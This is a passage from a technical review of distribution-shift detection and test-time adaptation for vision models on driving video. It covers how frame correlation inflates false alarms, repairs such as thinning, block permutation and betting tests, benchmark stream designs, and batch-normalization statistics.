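All three tests, in their standard form, assume that frames are independent. Suppose two windows of 500 frames are recorded under the same conditions, and a feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ and autocorrelation $0.9^k$ at lag $k$. The textbook standard error of the difference in means is $\sigma\sqrt{2/500} = 0.063\sigma$. This correlation multiplies the variance by about 19, so the true standard error is about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as large, or $0.28\sigma$. Each window estimates the mean only as precisely as about 26 independent frames would. A test that uses the textbook standard error and is designed for a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a rate of about 65%.

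MMD with ordinary shuffling fails for a similar reason. If one window contains a hundred near-copies of the same lorry, they raise the similarity within that window. Shuffling scatters them over both windows, so the real MMD looks extreme compared with the shuffled values. The classifier is the most vulnerable, because a random split puts near-copies of its training frames into the test half, and it can score close to 100% by recognizing the lorry. Training on the early part of each window and testing on the late part, with a gap between, removes most of this overlap, but the test frames are still correlated with each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames.

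Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) examines drift detectors, which are algorithms that signal when a stream's distribution seems to change. Many of them monitor a classifier's errors. The paper shows that correlated data generally produce correlated errors, with exceptions such as a classifier that is equally accurate on both classes, but it reports that the effect was small in practice, especially with 50 or more observations.

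Having many observations does little to prevent underestimating the standard error. In the example above, the standard error is too small by a factor of 3.9 with windows of 50 frames and 4.4 with windows of 5,000. A better explanation might be that a model's errors are often less correlated than the data, as the equal-accuracy exception suggests. That does not help an engineer who monitors brightness or features directly.

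In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) trained one classifier on the start of Electricity and another on the start of Airlines, a dataset of flight delays, then froze both. Their detector compared each classifier's current accuracy on each class with its accuracy in a warm-up window. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of runs on shuffled data would raise a false alarm. When the records of each class arrived in their original order, 68% to 99% of runs raised an alarm, although they had introduced no change.

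Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the original order also preserves real changes in the data. To find out how many came from correlation, Prati and de Faria divided the detector's statistics by an estimate of how much correlation inflates them. They also measured how often the detector caught a deliberate corruption of the classifier's inputs.

| | Alarms without an added change | Corruptions detected |
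|---|---|---|
| Electricity, uncorrected | 99% | 91–97% |
| Electricity, corrected | 22–25% | 9–29% |
| Airlines, uncorrected | 73–78% | 91–95% |
| Airlines, corrected | 45–51% | 60–81% |

The correction worked only partly on either dataset, and on Electricity it made the detector nearly useless. Its success also depended on how the correlation was estimated. An estimate from the 600-step warm-up window missed correlation at long lags and left false alarms at 56% to 74%. When Prati and de Faria did not first subtract a moving average, slow changes in the data counted as correlation, and both false alarms and detections fell almost to zero.

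False alarms can also go unnoticed because they sometimes improve accuracy. Žliobaitė simulated a detector that fired at random on the Electricity dataset. After each alarm, a classifier restarted and predicted the most common label since the restart. It was right 58% of the time with no alarms and 85% of the time with an alarm after every record, which made it repeat the last label. Only 6 of the 18 published results that Žliobaitė and colleagues collected for this dataset beat 85%. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) also found that detectors with more alarms usually led to higher accuracy on real streams. A better way to choose a detector is therefore to insert known changes into a stable recording and count missed changes and false alarms directly.

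### Repairs

Thinning is the easiest fix. With autocorrelation $0.9^k$, keeping every 22nd frame reduces the correlation between neighbours to about 0.1. Each window of 500 then has 23 frames, and the textbook standard error is only about 10% too small. Thinning discards a little information, since the full window was equivalent to 26 independent frames. Any standard test can be used on the remaining frames.

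Block permutation keeps all the frames. The engineer cuts both windows into blocks longer than the correlation lasts and shuffles whole blocks between the windows, so near-copies stay together. This can take a lot of data, because the number of blocks limits how small the p-value can be. Two windows of 500 frames each, cut into blocks of 100, give ten blocks, which can be split into two windows in 252 ways. MMD doesn't change when the two windows swap places, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. Blocks of 250 give four blocks and six possible splits, so the smallest p-value is one third and the test can't detect a shift at the 5% level.

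The false-alarm rate is also not automatically exact. *DOMIC* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in how variables depend on each other, proves that its false-alarm rate is exact when the blocks are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Blocks with only short-range dependence may not be exchangeable, because the end of one block still resembles the start of the next. For a different block-based test, *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) removes $m$ observations at each boundary when dependence reaches $m$ steps. In a stable stretch, doing the same leaves independent blocks with the same distribution, which are exchangeable. *DOMIC*'s proof also does not cover a block length chosen from the data under test, which is another reason to measure correlation first, on a separate stretch.

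Bootstrap methods estimate how much a statistic would vary between recordings. The moving-block bootstrap draws blocks at random, with repeats, joins them into a new series and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages over a few thousand series gives a standard error that includes the correlation within blocks. For MMD, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) leaves the frames in place and multiplies each one's contribution by a random weight, with similar weights for neighbouring frames. The resulting values show how large the MMD could get through correlation alone. This estimate is approximate, improves with sample size, and requires stable conditions within each window, which excludes windows that include part of dusk.

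Another approach removes the predictable part of the signal by fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the previous few, and monitoring its prediction errors. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends this when autocorrelation is serious, after finding that its unadjusted detector could end up raising alarms constantly. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compared three detectors on network traffic, with thresholds set so that each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million steps. The detector that ignored correlation needed a much higher threshold. The detector that included the autoregressive model in its test found more changes than the one that only monitored prediction errors, and it was at least as fast on average for changes both detected.

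Thresholds can also come from in-order recordings of ordinary days, without modeling the correlation. In Prati and de Faria's experiment, this eliminated the false alarms, but the detector missed almost every corruption because the ordinary variation was as large as the change they wanted to find. The method suits a camera whose normal days are similar.

An operator with many cars can remove temporal correlation most cleanly by taking one frame from each drive. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) prove that single observations from independent recordings, each taken at a random time, form an independent sample that has drift exactly when the underlying distribution changes. In their simulations, a detector using such samples raised an alarm only when that distribution had changed. Given one recording, the detector located a jump to within two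 samples whether or not the underlying distribution had changed, and it flagged every point on a smooth wave. Over many simulated recordings, standard tests of the underlying distribution gave the same p-values whether or not it had changed. As with the coin flip, one recording was not enough to determine whether the underlying distribution had changed.

None of these experiments used video. At 30 frames a second, the correlation between neighbouring frames can be much stronger than between half-hourly prices, so the percentages are a reason for caution but not an estimate of the effect in video.

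### Continuous monitoring and betting tests

A deployed monitor tests for shift repeatedly. If each test has a false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and the results are independent, the average wait for a false alarm is about $1/\alpha$ tests, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and a test on every frame of 30-frame-per-second video, the average wait is about 33 seconds. Overlapping windows make the results dependent, so this rule is unreliable for them. In Prati and de Faria's artificial streams, whose classification errors were independent, a standard threshold applied at every step produced a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs.

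Tests based on betting were designed for repeated looks. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, apply one to the entropy of a model's predictions. They first record the entropies on unlabelled images from the training conditions. Each new entropy becomes a number $u_j$ between 0 and 1, the share of recorded entropies that are no larger. If nothing has changed, $u_j$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The test starts with imaginary wealth $S_0 = 1$ and updates it after each image:

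$$S_j = S_{j-1}\left(1+\varepsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\right).$$

The stake $\varepsilon_j$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images. A positive stake is a bet that the model is less certain than usual. With a stake of 1, $u_j = 0.9$ multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and $u_j = 0.1$ multiplies it by 0.6. In a fair game the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

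This guarantee fails when frames are correlated. The game is fair only if the expected value of $u_j$, given all earlier frames, is 0.5, and an average of 0.5 over the whole stream is not enough. Suppose a dirty lorry keeps $u_j$ at 0.9 for one second, or 30 frames. A constant stake of 1 would turn a wealth of 1 into $1.4^{30}$, or about 24,000, with no change in conditions. Bar and colleagues adjust the stake gradually from past results, which would slow the growth, but a stake that follows recent results still gains when frames repeat. Their experiments draw images at random from each type of corruption, so they do not test this case. They show that the test can detect even the mildest brightness corruption in ImageNet-C.

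Thinning can restore an approximate guarantee. If the monitor bets only on frames $k$ apart, the expected value of $u_j$ given the past differs from 0.5 by at most the mixing coefficient $\phi(k)$. Since stakes never exceed 2 in size, the false-alarm probability over $n$ bets is at most

$$\alpha\,(1+2\phi(k))^n.$$

For 1,000 bets with $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\phi(k) = 0.0001$, the limit is 1.2%. With $\phi(k) = 0.01$, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Spacing the bets a few seconds apart may be enough for repeated views of one lorry, but the bets would have to be much further apart for twenty-minute class bursts.

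### Class burst or change of conditions

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor might raise an alarm when only the class mix changes. Monitoring feature statistics has the same weakness. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, fed corrupted images to a frozen model that normalized with batch statistics. The features' variances stayed close to their training values when classes were balanced but moved far from them during class bursts. A monitor tracking those variances could easily report a change of conditions when only the order of the images had changed.

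If an alarm starts and ends with a long run of one predicted class, without any reset, a burst is the likely cause. To check, the engineer can compare frames with the same predicted class, such as cars before the alarm with cars during it. A burst should leave little difference between them, while rain or dusk should still produce one. Prati and de Faria's results support separating the classes, although their method uses true labels. When only the class mix changed, a common detector that tracks the overall error rate raised alarms in up to 70 percentage points more runs than under stable conditions. Their detector, which tracked each class separately, showed almost no increase on average.

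Another check is to compare the alarm statistic with the share of each predicted class over time. Two slowly varying series often correlate by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline. Prati and de Faria obtained one by shifting one series in time relative to the other and wrapping its end round to its start, which preserves the autocorrelation of both. On Electricity, chance correlations reached about 0.13. The correlation between the class mix and the F1 score, a common accuracy measure, was 0.55, so the score probably followed the mix.

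The opposite mistake, taking a shift for a burst of one class, can happen when a change of conditions alters the predictions. In fog, a model trained on daylight images might label nearly every road user a car, so its predictions look like those from a motorway. The map may show that the vehicle is still in town. The features of the supposed cars will also have changed, as will parts of the image that don't depend on the class, such as the sky and the road surface. If doubt remains, a person can label a few dozen frames spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. If many of the "cars" turn out to be cyclists and pedestrians, the model is mislabeling them in the fog and there is no real burst of cars.

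## Building test streams that vary each factor

Researchers don't control the distribution shift or temporal correlation in a recorded drive, and the two often occur together, as when darkness falls just as the car leaves town. To vary one without the other, they build test streams from labelled images and choose the order themselves. Most start from CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

### Changing the conditions

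The most widely used protocol comes from CoTTA, an adaptation method from 2022. The model receives every image with one corruption, in random order, then every image with the next, and is not told when the corruption changes. Maharana and colleagues give the usual sizes as 15 blocks of 10,000 images for CIFAR-10-C and 15 blocks of 5,000 for ImageNet-C. Some tests repeat the whole sequence ten times. In one pass, the total shift $V_T$ comes only from the 14 jumps between blocks. The images within a block are independent, so there is no temporal correlation.

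The difficulty of a jump depends on which corruptions are neighbours. In *DPCore*, Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2024) adapted a model to Gaussian noise and then tested it on other corruptions. On shot noise, which looks similar, the error was 40.4%, almost as low as after adapting to shot noise itself (39.9%). On low-contrast images, the adaptation raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%. One of the streams in *SloMo-Fast* (2025) places blocks from different families of corruption next to each other, such as noise and then blur, which should make the jumps larger without changing the images.

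Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *RDumb* that the ImageNet-C sequence of blocks has other weaknesses as a test of long-term adaptation: it is too short, its difficulty varies too much from block to block, and real conditions often change smoothly. Their alternative, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and gradually exchanges one for the other. They divided the 0-to-5 severity scale into steps of 0.25 and measured a frozen network's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination of two corruptions and two severities.

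A CCC stream might begin with Gaussian noise alone, at the severity where the frozen network's accuracy is closest to a target such as 17%. Each step either lowers the severity of the noise by 0.25 or raises that of motion blur by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target. Once the noise reaches zero, a third corruption replaces the blur in the same way. Each replacement takes at most 40 steps, and the experimenter controls its speed by drawing 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step.

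Constant difficulty makes the results easier to interpret. In a sequence of blocks, an adapting model's error may rise only because the new corruption is harder. In CCC, the frozen model's error stays roughly level, so a lasting rise in the adapting model's error is probably caused by the adaptation. The calibration used only one network, a ResNet-50, so a different model's frozen error may not stay level and would need checking.

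Each CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the block sequence that Press and colleagues compared it with. That sequence has 50,000 images per corruption instead of the usual 5,000. The extra length can change whether a method beats the frozen model. ETA, an entropy-minimizing method, reached 43.8% accuracy on the blocks, where the frozen model had 18.0%. On CCC at medium difficulty, ETA's accuracy was 1.1% and the frozen model's was 17.3%. The photographs are less varied than the length suggests, because all 7.5 million images come from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, each of which is used about 150 times with a new crop or corruption.

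Conditions can also change gradually without any image showing an intermediate state. *BECoTTA* (Lee, Yoon and Hwang, 2024) introduces such a stream, Continual Gradual Shifts (CGS), built from driving scenes. The probability of drawing an image from one condition falls while the probability of drawing from the next rises. At dusk, for example, a CGS-style stream would include slightly more night images and slightly fewer daylight ones each minute, whereas in a CCC-style stream every image would get a little darker each minute.

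$V_T$ is the same for these two versions of dusk. If average brightness falls from 90 to 10 over forty minutes, darkening every image by 2 units a minute, as in CCC, gives a Wasserstein distance of 2 per minute. Replacing another 2.5% of the images each minute with night images 80 units darker, as in CGS, also gives 2. Batch statistics differ, however, because halfway through, a CCC batch has one typical brightness, while a CGS batch mixes two and has a mean that matches hardly any of its images. A description of a test stream should therefore specify whether the images themselves change or only the mixture.

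In all these streams, each condition lasts a long time and changes come at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues proposed Continual Dynamic Change (CDC), in which conditions return at irregular intervals and last for varying lengths of time, like sun, tunnels and valley fog on a mountain road. ViDA, an earlier adaptation method, had an error of 43.4% on ImageNet-C when conditions came in regular blocks and 52.1% under CDC. Short-lived conditions leave a method little time to adapt, and batches near a boundary contain images from several conditions.

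Maharana and colleagues also describe streams that repeat a sequence of conditions to test whether a model can reuse what it learned on an earlier visit. The experimenter has to compare the error on the first few batches of each return to a condition with the error on the first few batches of the first visit, because the average error over the whole stream does not measure reuse.

### Putting the classes in bursts

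All the methods above change the distribution shift but leave the classes in random order. To create label correlation, Gong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues reorder the images using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. *Supplementary Materials for Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* describes the steps. The experimenter divides the stream into $T$ consecutive slots, then draws $T$ shares from the Dirichlet distribution for each class and distributes the class's images among the slots in those proportions.

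Suppose there are three slots and 100 images each of cars and pedestrians. If the slots get 85%, 10% and 5% of the cars and 2%, 8% and 90% of the pedestrians, the first slot has 85 cars and 2 pedestrians, and the last has 5 cars and 90 pedestrians. Every image still appears once, so the overall class frequencies do not change.

The parameter $\delta$ controls how uneven the shares are. When it is large, each class spreads evenly over the slots. As it approaches zero, nearly all of a class lands in one slot. If every slot has the same parameter $\delta$, the shares $q_1,\dots,q_T$ of a class satisfy

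$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i^2\right] = \frac{1+\delta}{1+T\delta}.$$

The inverse of this number is roughly the number of slots the class occupies. Both papers use $\delta = 0.1` by default. With 10 slots, a class then occupies about 1.8 of them, so a class of 1,000 images arrives in bursts of about 550. With 100 slots, it occupies about 10, and the bursts shrink to about 100 images. The same $\delta$ can therefore produce streams with very different correlation. The written procedure also does not specify whether the images inside a slot are shuffled or arrive one class at a time. The average run length, or the share of neighbouring images with the same label, describes the resulting stream better than $\delta$ does.

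A Markov chain gives more direct control. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UniTTA*, generate the class sequence by keeping the current class with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moving to one of the others, all equally likely. An average run is $1/(1-\alpha)$ images long. With $n$ classes that share the same $\alpha$, the correlation between labels $k$ images apart is $a^k$, where

$$a = \frac{n\alpha-1}{n-1}.$$

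This is the same pattern as in the autoregressive series, so the exact factor $(1+a)/(1-a)$ for the effective sample size applies. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.95$, the average run is 20 images and the factor is 35. If the classes have different values of $\alpha$, their overall frequencies also differ. A class that stays with probability 0.99 appears five times as often as one that stays with probability 0.95, so changing only one class's run length also changes the class mix.

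### Combining shift and class bursts

Yuan and colleagues' "practical" protocol, introduced with their method RoTTA, keeps the blocks of corruptions and applies the Dirichlet reordering separately inside each block. Their supplement reports results on ten such streams from CIFAR-10-C, each with the corruptions in a different order. The frozen model's error was 43.5% on all ten. RoTTA's error ranged from 25.2% to 27.7%, and its lead over the next best method, by Gong and colleagues, ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Testing on only one order could therefore have shown a lead more than twice as large as testing on another.

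Du and colleagues came closer to a design that can separate the effects of shift and correlation. They use one Markov chain to choose the condition and another, independent chain to choose the class. Each chain can be random, correlated or "continual", meaning that it stays in one state for a long time before moving to the next. Each can also visit its states equally or unequally often. This gives six settings for the condition and six for the class, or 36 streams. Conditions still change abruptly, and the images for each combination of condition and class are separate photographs.

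### Showing the same object again

Class bursts made in these ways have label correlation without frame repetition, because consecutive "car" images show different cars.

In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters by duplicating images within each batch of correlated CIFAR-10-C streams. The duplicates imitate tracklets, which are short runs of crops that follow one object through a video.

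| Method | Error with class bursts | Error with duplicated images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Batch statistics only | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| Tent | 75.3% | 85.1% |
| CoTTA | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| RoTTA | 27.6% | 66.8% |

RoTTA beats the frozen model by 16.5 percentage points on the ordinary test, so an engineer relying on that test would prefer it. With duplicated images, the frozen model is better by 22.7 points. RoTTA updates from a memory bank balanced by class, which helps protect it against class bursts but evidently doesn't protect it enough against duplicates.

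The size of the increase may not carry over to video, because real frames of one car differ slightly and these copies were identical. Duplication also leaves fewer distinct images in a batch, which can lengthen runs of the same class, so some of the increase could come from stronger label correlation. Harder images cannot explain the increase, because the frozen model's error did not change when images were duplicated.

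Alhuwaider and colleagues then built Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD), a dataset of real tracklets. They started from TrackingNet, a dataset of YouTube videos with a box marked around a moving object. They cut a square out of every fifth frame, with sides 10% longer than the box's longest side, and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. ITD has more than 220,000 images of over 23,000 objects in 21 classes.

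They arrange the images into three streams. The simplest has one frame from each tracklet, in random order. The second plays each tracklet from start to finish, which adds frame repetition, but still puts the tracklets in random order. The hardest also groups tracklets of the same class, using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.0001. Tent's average error was 46.8% on the single frames and 94.0% on the tracklets in random order, close to the 95% expected from guessing among 21 equally common classes.

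The single-frame stream contains only about a tenth of the images, so comparisons with it do not hold the images fixed. ITD's 220,000 images of 23,000 objects average about ten per object, but the paper's appendix gives 64 frames per tracklet, exactly one batch. Depending on which figure is right, a batch contains about six objects or only one. This makes a large difference to batch statistics, so anyone using ITD should count the frames.

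ITD's repetition comes from real video, but its shift comes from the same artificial weather, blur and noise corruptions as in ImageNet-C. In the main experiments, each stream has one corruption at the highest severity, so conditions are far from the training data but do not change. Another experiment varies the severity within a tracklet, much faster than weather usually changes.

### Streams from real and simulated drives

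Gong and colleagues made a driving stream from KITTI, a dataset of driving footage recorded in a city, in the country and on motorways. They kept the frames in order and cropped each to its largest labelled object. To add rain, they estimated the depth of every point in each frame and used it to render rainfall of 200 mm an hour. The frozen model's error was 7.4% on its source data and 12.3% in the rain. The order and repetition are natural, but the rain is artificial and equally heavy throughout.

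More recent work has moved from classifying image crops to testing complete driving systems. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, play recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset in order, with added corruptions such as fog and noise, and measure predicted collisions and errors in the planned path. They reset the model at every scene boundary, so the test doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a whole drive. Because the scenes are recorded, a bad plan also doesn't change later camera images, as it would in a real drive.

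SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, has gradual changes in weather and daylight and keeps frames in their natural order, but all its images are computer-generated. CLAD-C has images of real road users in chronological order, by day and by night. The 2023 study that introduced the adaptation method AR-TTA used both datasets. Of the streams described here, a chronological recording like CLAD-C is the most realistic test but the least informative about causes, because the roads and traffic differ between day and night as well as the light.

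A test stream can present natural distribution shifts in an artificial order. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches of 126 classes, with unequal class frequencies. The differences between these image types do not come from applied corruptions, but a camera would not record a stream that moves from photographs to clip art.

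| Stream | Shift | Correlation | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA blocks | Abrupt, at regular intervals | None | Gradual or irregular change |
| CCC | Gradual, within each image | None | Class bursts, frame repetition |
| CGS | Gradual, through the mixture | None added | Intermediate conditions |
| CDC | Abrupt, irregular, recurring | None added | Gradual change, frame repetition |
| Practical protocol | Abrupt blocks | Class bursts | Frame repetition, separate control |
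| UniTTA | Abrupt, several patterns | Class bursts, several patterns | Gradual change, frame repetition |
| ITD | Usually one fixed corruption | Frame repetition, optional class bursts | Natural shift |
| KITTI with rain | One rendered intensity | Recorded order | Natural or changing rain |
| nuScenes with corruptions | Artificial | Recorded order within a scene | Adaptation across scenes |
| SHIFT | Simulated weather and daylight | Simulated driving | Real images |
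| CLAD-C | Natural day and night | Chronological order | Separate control |

### A grid of nine streams

An engineer with an archive of labelled drives can combine the useful parts of these designs by cutting the archive into tracklets, sorting them by lighting conditions, and changing only the order in which they arrive. Each image keeps its real appearance, so the test doesn't need artificial corruption.

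Suppose the archive yields 10,000 tracklets of ten frames each, with 500 tracklets for every combination of four classes and five light levels, from afternoon to night. Each stream uses all 100,000 frames once. The light falls through the five levels and then rises through them again, and the engineer sets the speed of shift by choosing how long the stream stays at each level before moving to the next.

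| Speed of shift | Frames per visit | Day–night cycles | $V_T$ compared with slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 400 | 25 | 25 |

At each speed, the engineer makes three versions with different correlation:

- For the weakest correlation, shuffle all the frames recorded at the same level of light and deal them out over every visit to that level. Shuffling only within a 400-frame visit would leave frames of the same car too close together.
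- For intermediate correlation, keep each tracklet intact but put the tracklets at each level in random order. About 92% of neighbouring frames now have the same label, compared with 25% in the shuffled version.
- For the strongest correlation, also group the tracklets into bursts of ten from one class, or 100 frames. Every visit consists of complete rounds of the four classes, with the classes in a new random order each round.

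Complete rounds keep the class mix the same at every level of light, so dusk does not coincide with a change in traffic. They also prevent conditions from changing in the middle of a burst, so cases such as the car entering a tunnel on the motorway need a separate test.

The engineer first runs the frozen model on all nine streams. Its average error must be the same on each, because they all contain the same images. If the error differs, some images are missing or duplicated, or the model's predictions for one frame depend on other frames, perhaps because its normalization layers still use batch statistics. Next, the engineer runs the adapting model on each stream from the same starting weights, and repeats the experiment with several random orders.

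Suppose the adapting model's error is 20% with slow shift and shuffled frames. Fast shift alone raises it to 23%, and strong correlation alone raises it to 30%. If the two effects added up, fast shift with strong correlation would give 33%. If the error were 45% instead, the extra 12 points would come from the interaction between the two factors, which testing each factor separately would not reveal.

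An intact tracklet repeats both the object and its class, so either repetition could cause an increase between the shuffled and intermediate versions. To separate the two causes, the engineer can randomly swap frames in the intermediate stream among tracklets of the same class and light level. The images and the order of the labels stay the same, but consecutive frames show different cars. Any difference from the original intermediate stream is then due to frame repetition. This comparison avoids the ambiguity in the experiment with duplicated images.

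With a fixed set of images, a faster shift also means more returns to each condition, which could help a model that retains what it learned earlier. Reordering the images cannot remove this confound, but comparing first visits with later ones shows whether the returns help. For a control with no shift during the stream, the engineer can run each light level separately, starting from the source model each time, and average the five errors.

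## Setting the normalization statistics

A network with batch normalization needs a mean and a variance for each channel, which must be computed from some set of images. Suppose one channel helps to separate lorries from cars. In the daylight training images, which show equal numbers of each, the channel averages −1 for lorries and +1 for cars, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. The overall mean is 0, and the overall variance is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from variation within the classes and 1 from the difference between their means. Later layers treat a positive normalized value as a sign of a car.

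Rain then adds 3 to every value, so that lorries average 2 and cars average 4. The normalized values depend on where the statistics come from:

| Source of the statistics | Mean | Variance | Average lorry | Average car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight training images | 0 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rainy batch, half lorries and half cars | 3 | 1.25 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rainy batch, cars only | 4 | 0.25 | none present | 0 |
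| Rainy batch, lorries only | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | none present |

With the training statistics, both classes are on the positive side, so lorries look like cars. Normalizing with the balanced batch's statistics removes the shift and puts both classes back where they were in daylight. Normalizing with the statistics of the batch of cars removes the class signal along with the effect of the rain, so half the cars fall below zero and look like lorries. A batch of lorries normalized with its own statistics has the same mean and variance as the normalized batch of cars, so this channel no longer helps to tell them apart.

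This can also happen when a batch contains more than one class. If 90% of the images show cars, the mean is 3.8, and about a third of the cars fall on the wrong side of zero (assuming a normal distribution within each class). A larger batch with the same mix has the same problem.

Correlation also makes the statistics noisier. The standard error of the mean is 0.14 for 64 independent images. If correlation reduces the effective batch size, as Zhou and colleagues define it, to 4 images, the standard error rises to 0.56, which is more than half the distance from the midpoint to either class. A longer batch does reduce this noise.

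### Testing the same images in two orders

In their 2022 reordering experiment, Gong and colleagues also tested Tent and their own method, NOTE. They used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with batches of 64. They used a ResNet-50 for the KITTI footage with rendered rain. The table gives errors averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, random order | CIFAR-10-C, class bursts | KITTI with rain |
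|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 21.6% | 73.4% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% |

Most of Tent's failure comes from normalizing with batch statistics. Adding its weight updates raises the error by only 3 points on the class bursts and about 4 on KITTI.

The results on KITTI are strong evidence against batch statistics, but they only weakly support NOTE. NOTE's error was 1.4 points below the frozen model's, which is less than the standard deviation of either method over the three runs (3.6 points for NOTE and 2.3 for the frozen model).

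Gong and colleagues also varied the batch size. Most of the methods that had failed on class bursts recovered with larger batches, because a larger batch contains more classes. Yuan and colleagues found the same. On the example drive, however, a batch that reaches beyond the motorway needs more than 36,000 frames, and in the twenty minutes it takes to record them, dusk can darken the images by 40 units. The statistics would then average over several light levels, and predictions that waited for the batch would come far too late.

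Later work confirms that batch statistics fail on real video. In *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024) fed a ResNet-50 the frames of two video datasets in order, with added noise, rain or snow. Batch statistics raised its error from 70.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet-VID and from 81.7% to 96.8% on LaSOT.

NOTE itself has performed less well in later tests. Yuan and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100-C with class bursts and one corruption after another. NOTE's error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last, and averaged 73.8%, compared with 46.4% for the frozen model. Tomar and colleagues found no such collapse in a similar test, but NOTE still did worse than the frozen model, with 53.8% error against 46.5%.

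### Blending training and batch statistics

A simple compromise, known as α-BN, takes a weighted average of the two sets of statistics:

$$\mu = w\,\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = w\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + (1-w)\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}.$$

In the rainy example with balanced batches, subtracting the blended mean puts the average lorry at $3w-1$ and the average car at $3w+1$, so the classes fall on opposite sides of zero when $w$ is below one third. With one-class batches, the averages are $2w$ for lorries and $4w$ for cars, which are both positive for any $w$ above zero. In this case, blending shrinks the shift and the distance between the classes by the same factor, so no weight can remove the shift and keep the distance.

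Between these extremes, the result depends on which class dominates. With $w = 0.2$ and 90% cars, the blended mean is 3.04, almost exactly the midpoint between the classes. With 90% lorries, it is 1.76, and the average lorry falls on the wrong side of it. A value of $w$ tuned on one kind of traffic may therefore work badly on another.

A high weight on the training statistics limits the harm from class bursts but leaves most of the shift uncorrected, while a low weight does the reverse. Blending the training and batch statistics needs no memory and no retraining, so it is easy to try. In Tomar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C with class bursts, the blend worked best with a batch size of one, where the batch statistics come from a single image.

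### Correcting each image by itself

NOTE's normalization layer, instance-aware batch normalization, takes that idea further. For image $b$ and channel $c$, it computes the mean $\tilde\mu_{b,c}$ over the $L$ positions in the channel's grid and compares it with the stored training mean $\bar\mu_c$. A small difference could be chance. If the positions were independent draws from the training distribution, the standard error of the image's mean would be $s_c = \bar\sigma_c/\sqrt{L}$. The layer ignores differences of up to $\alpha$ standard errors and corrects only for the excess:

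$$\mu_{b,c} = \bar\mu_c + \psi(\tilde\mu_{b,c}-\bar\mu_c;\ \alpha s_c), \qquad
\psi(x;\lambda)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0).$$

The function $\psi$ is called a soft threshold, and $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$. The layer treats the variance the same way, with a standard error of $\bar\sigma_c^2\sqrt{2/(L-1)}$. When $\alpha = 0$, the layer normalizes each image with only that image's statistics. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, the layer becomes ordinary batch normalization with stored statistics. Gong and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ throughout.

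If the lorry-and-car channel has an 8-by-8 grid, then $L = 64$, the standard error is 0.14, and the threshold is 0.56. The layer subtracts 3.44 from a rainy car image's mean of 4 and 1.44 from a rainy lorry image's mean of 2, leaving 0.56 in both cases. A single image is not enough to separate the rain's effect on the mean from the object's. But the pattern across positions remains, so the network can still recognize objects by where the channel is strong and weak.

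Because the layer uses no other images, correlation cannot affect it. On CIFAR-10-C, the layer alone had an error of 24.6% in both orders, well below the frozen model's 42.3%. However, the layer cannot use many images to learn what a lasting shift looks like.

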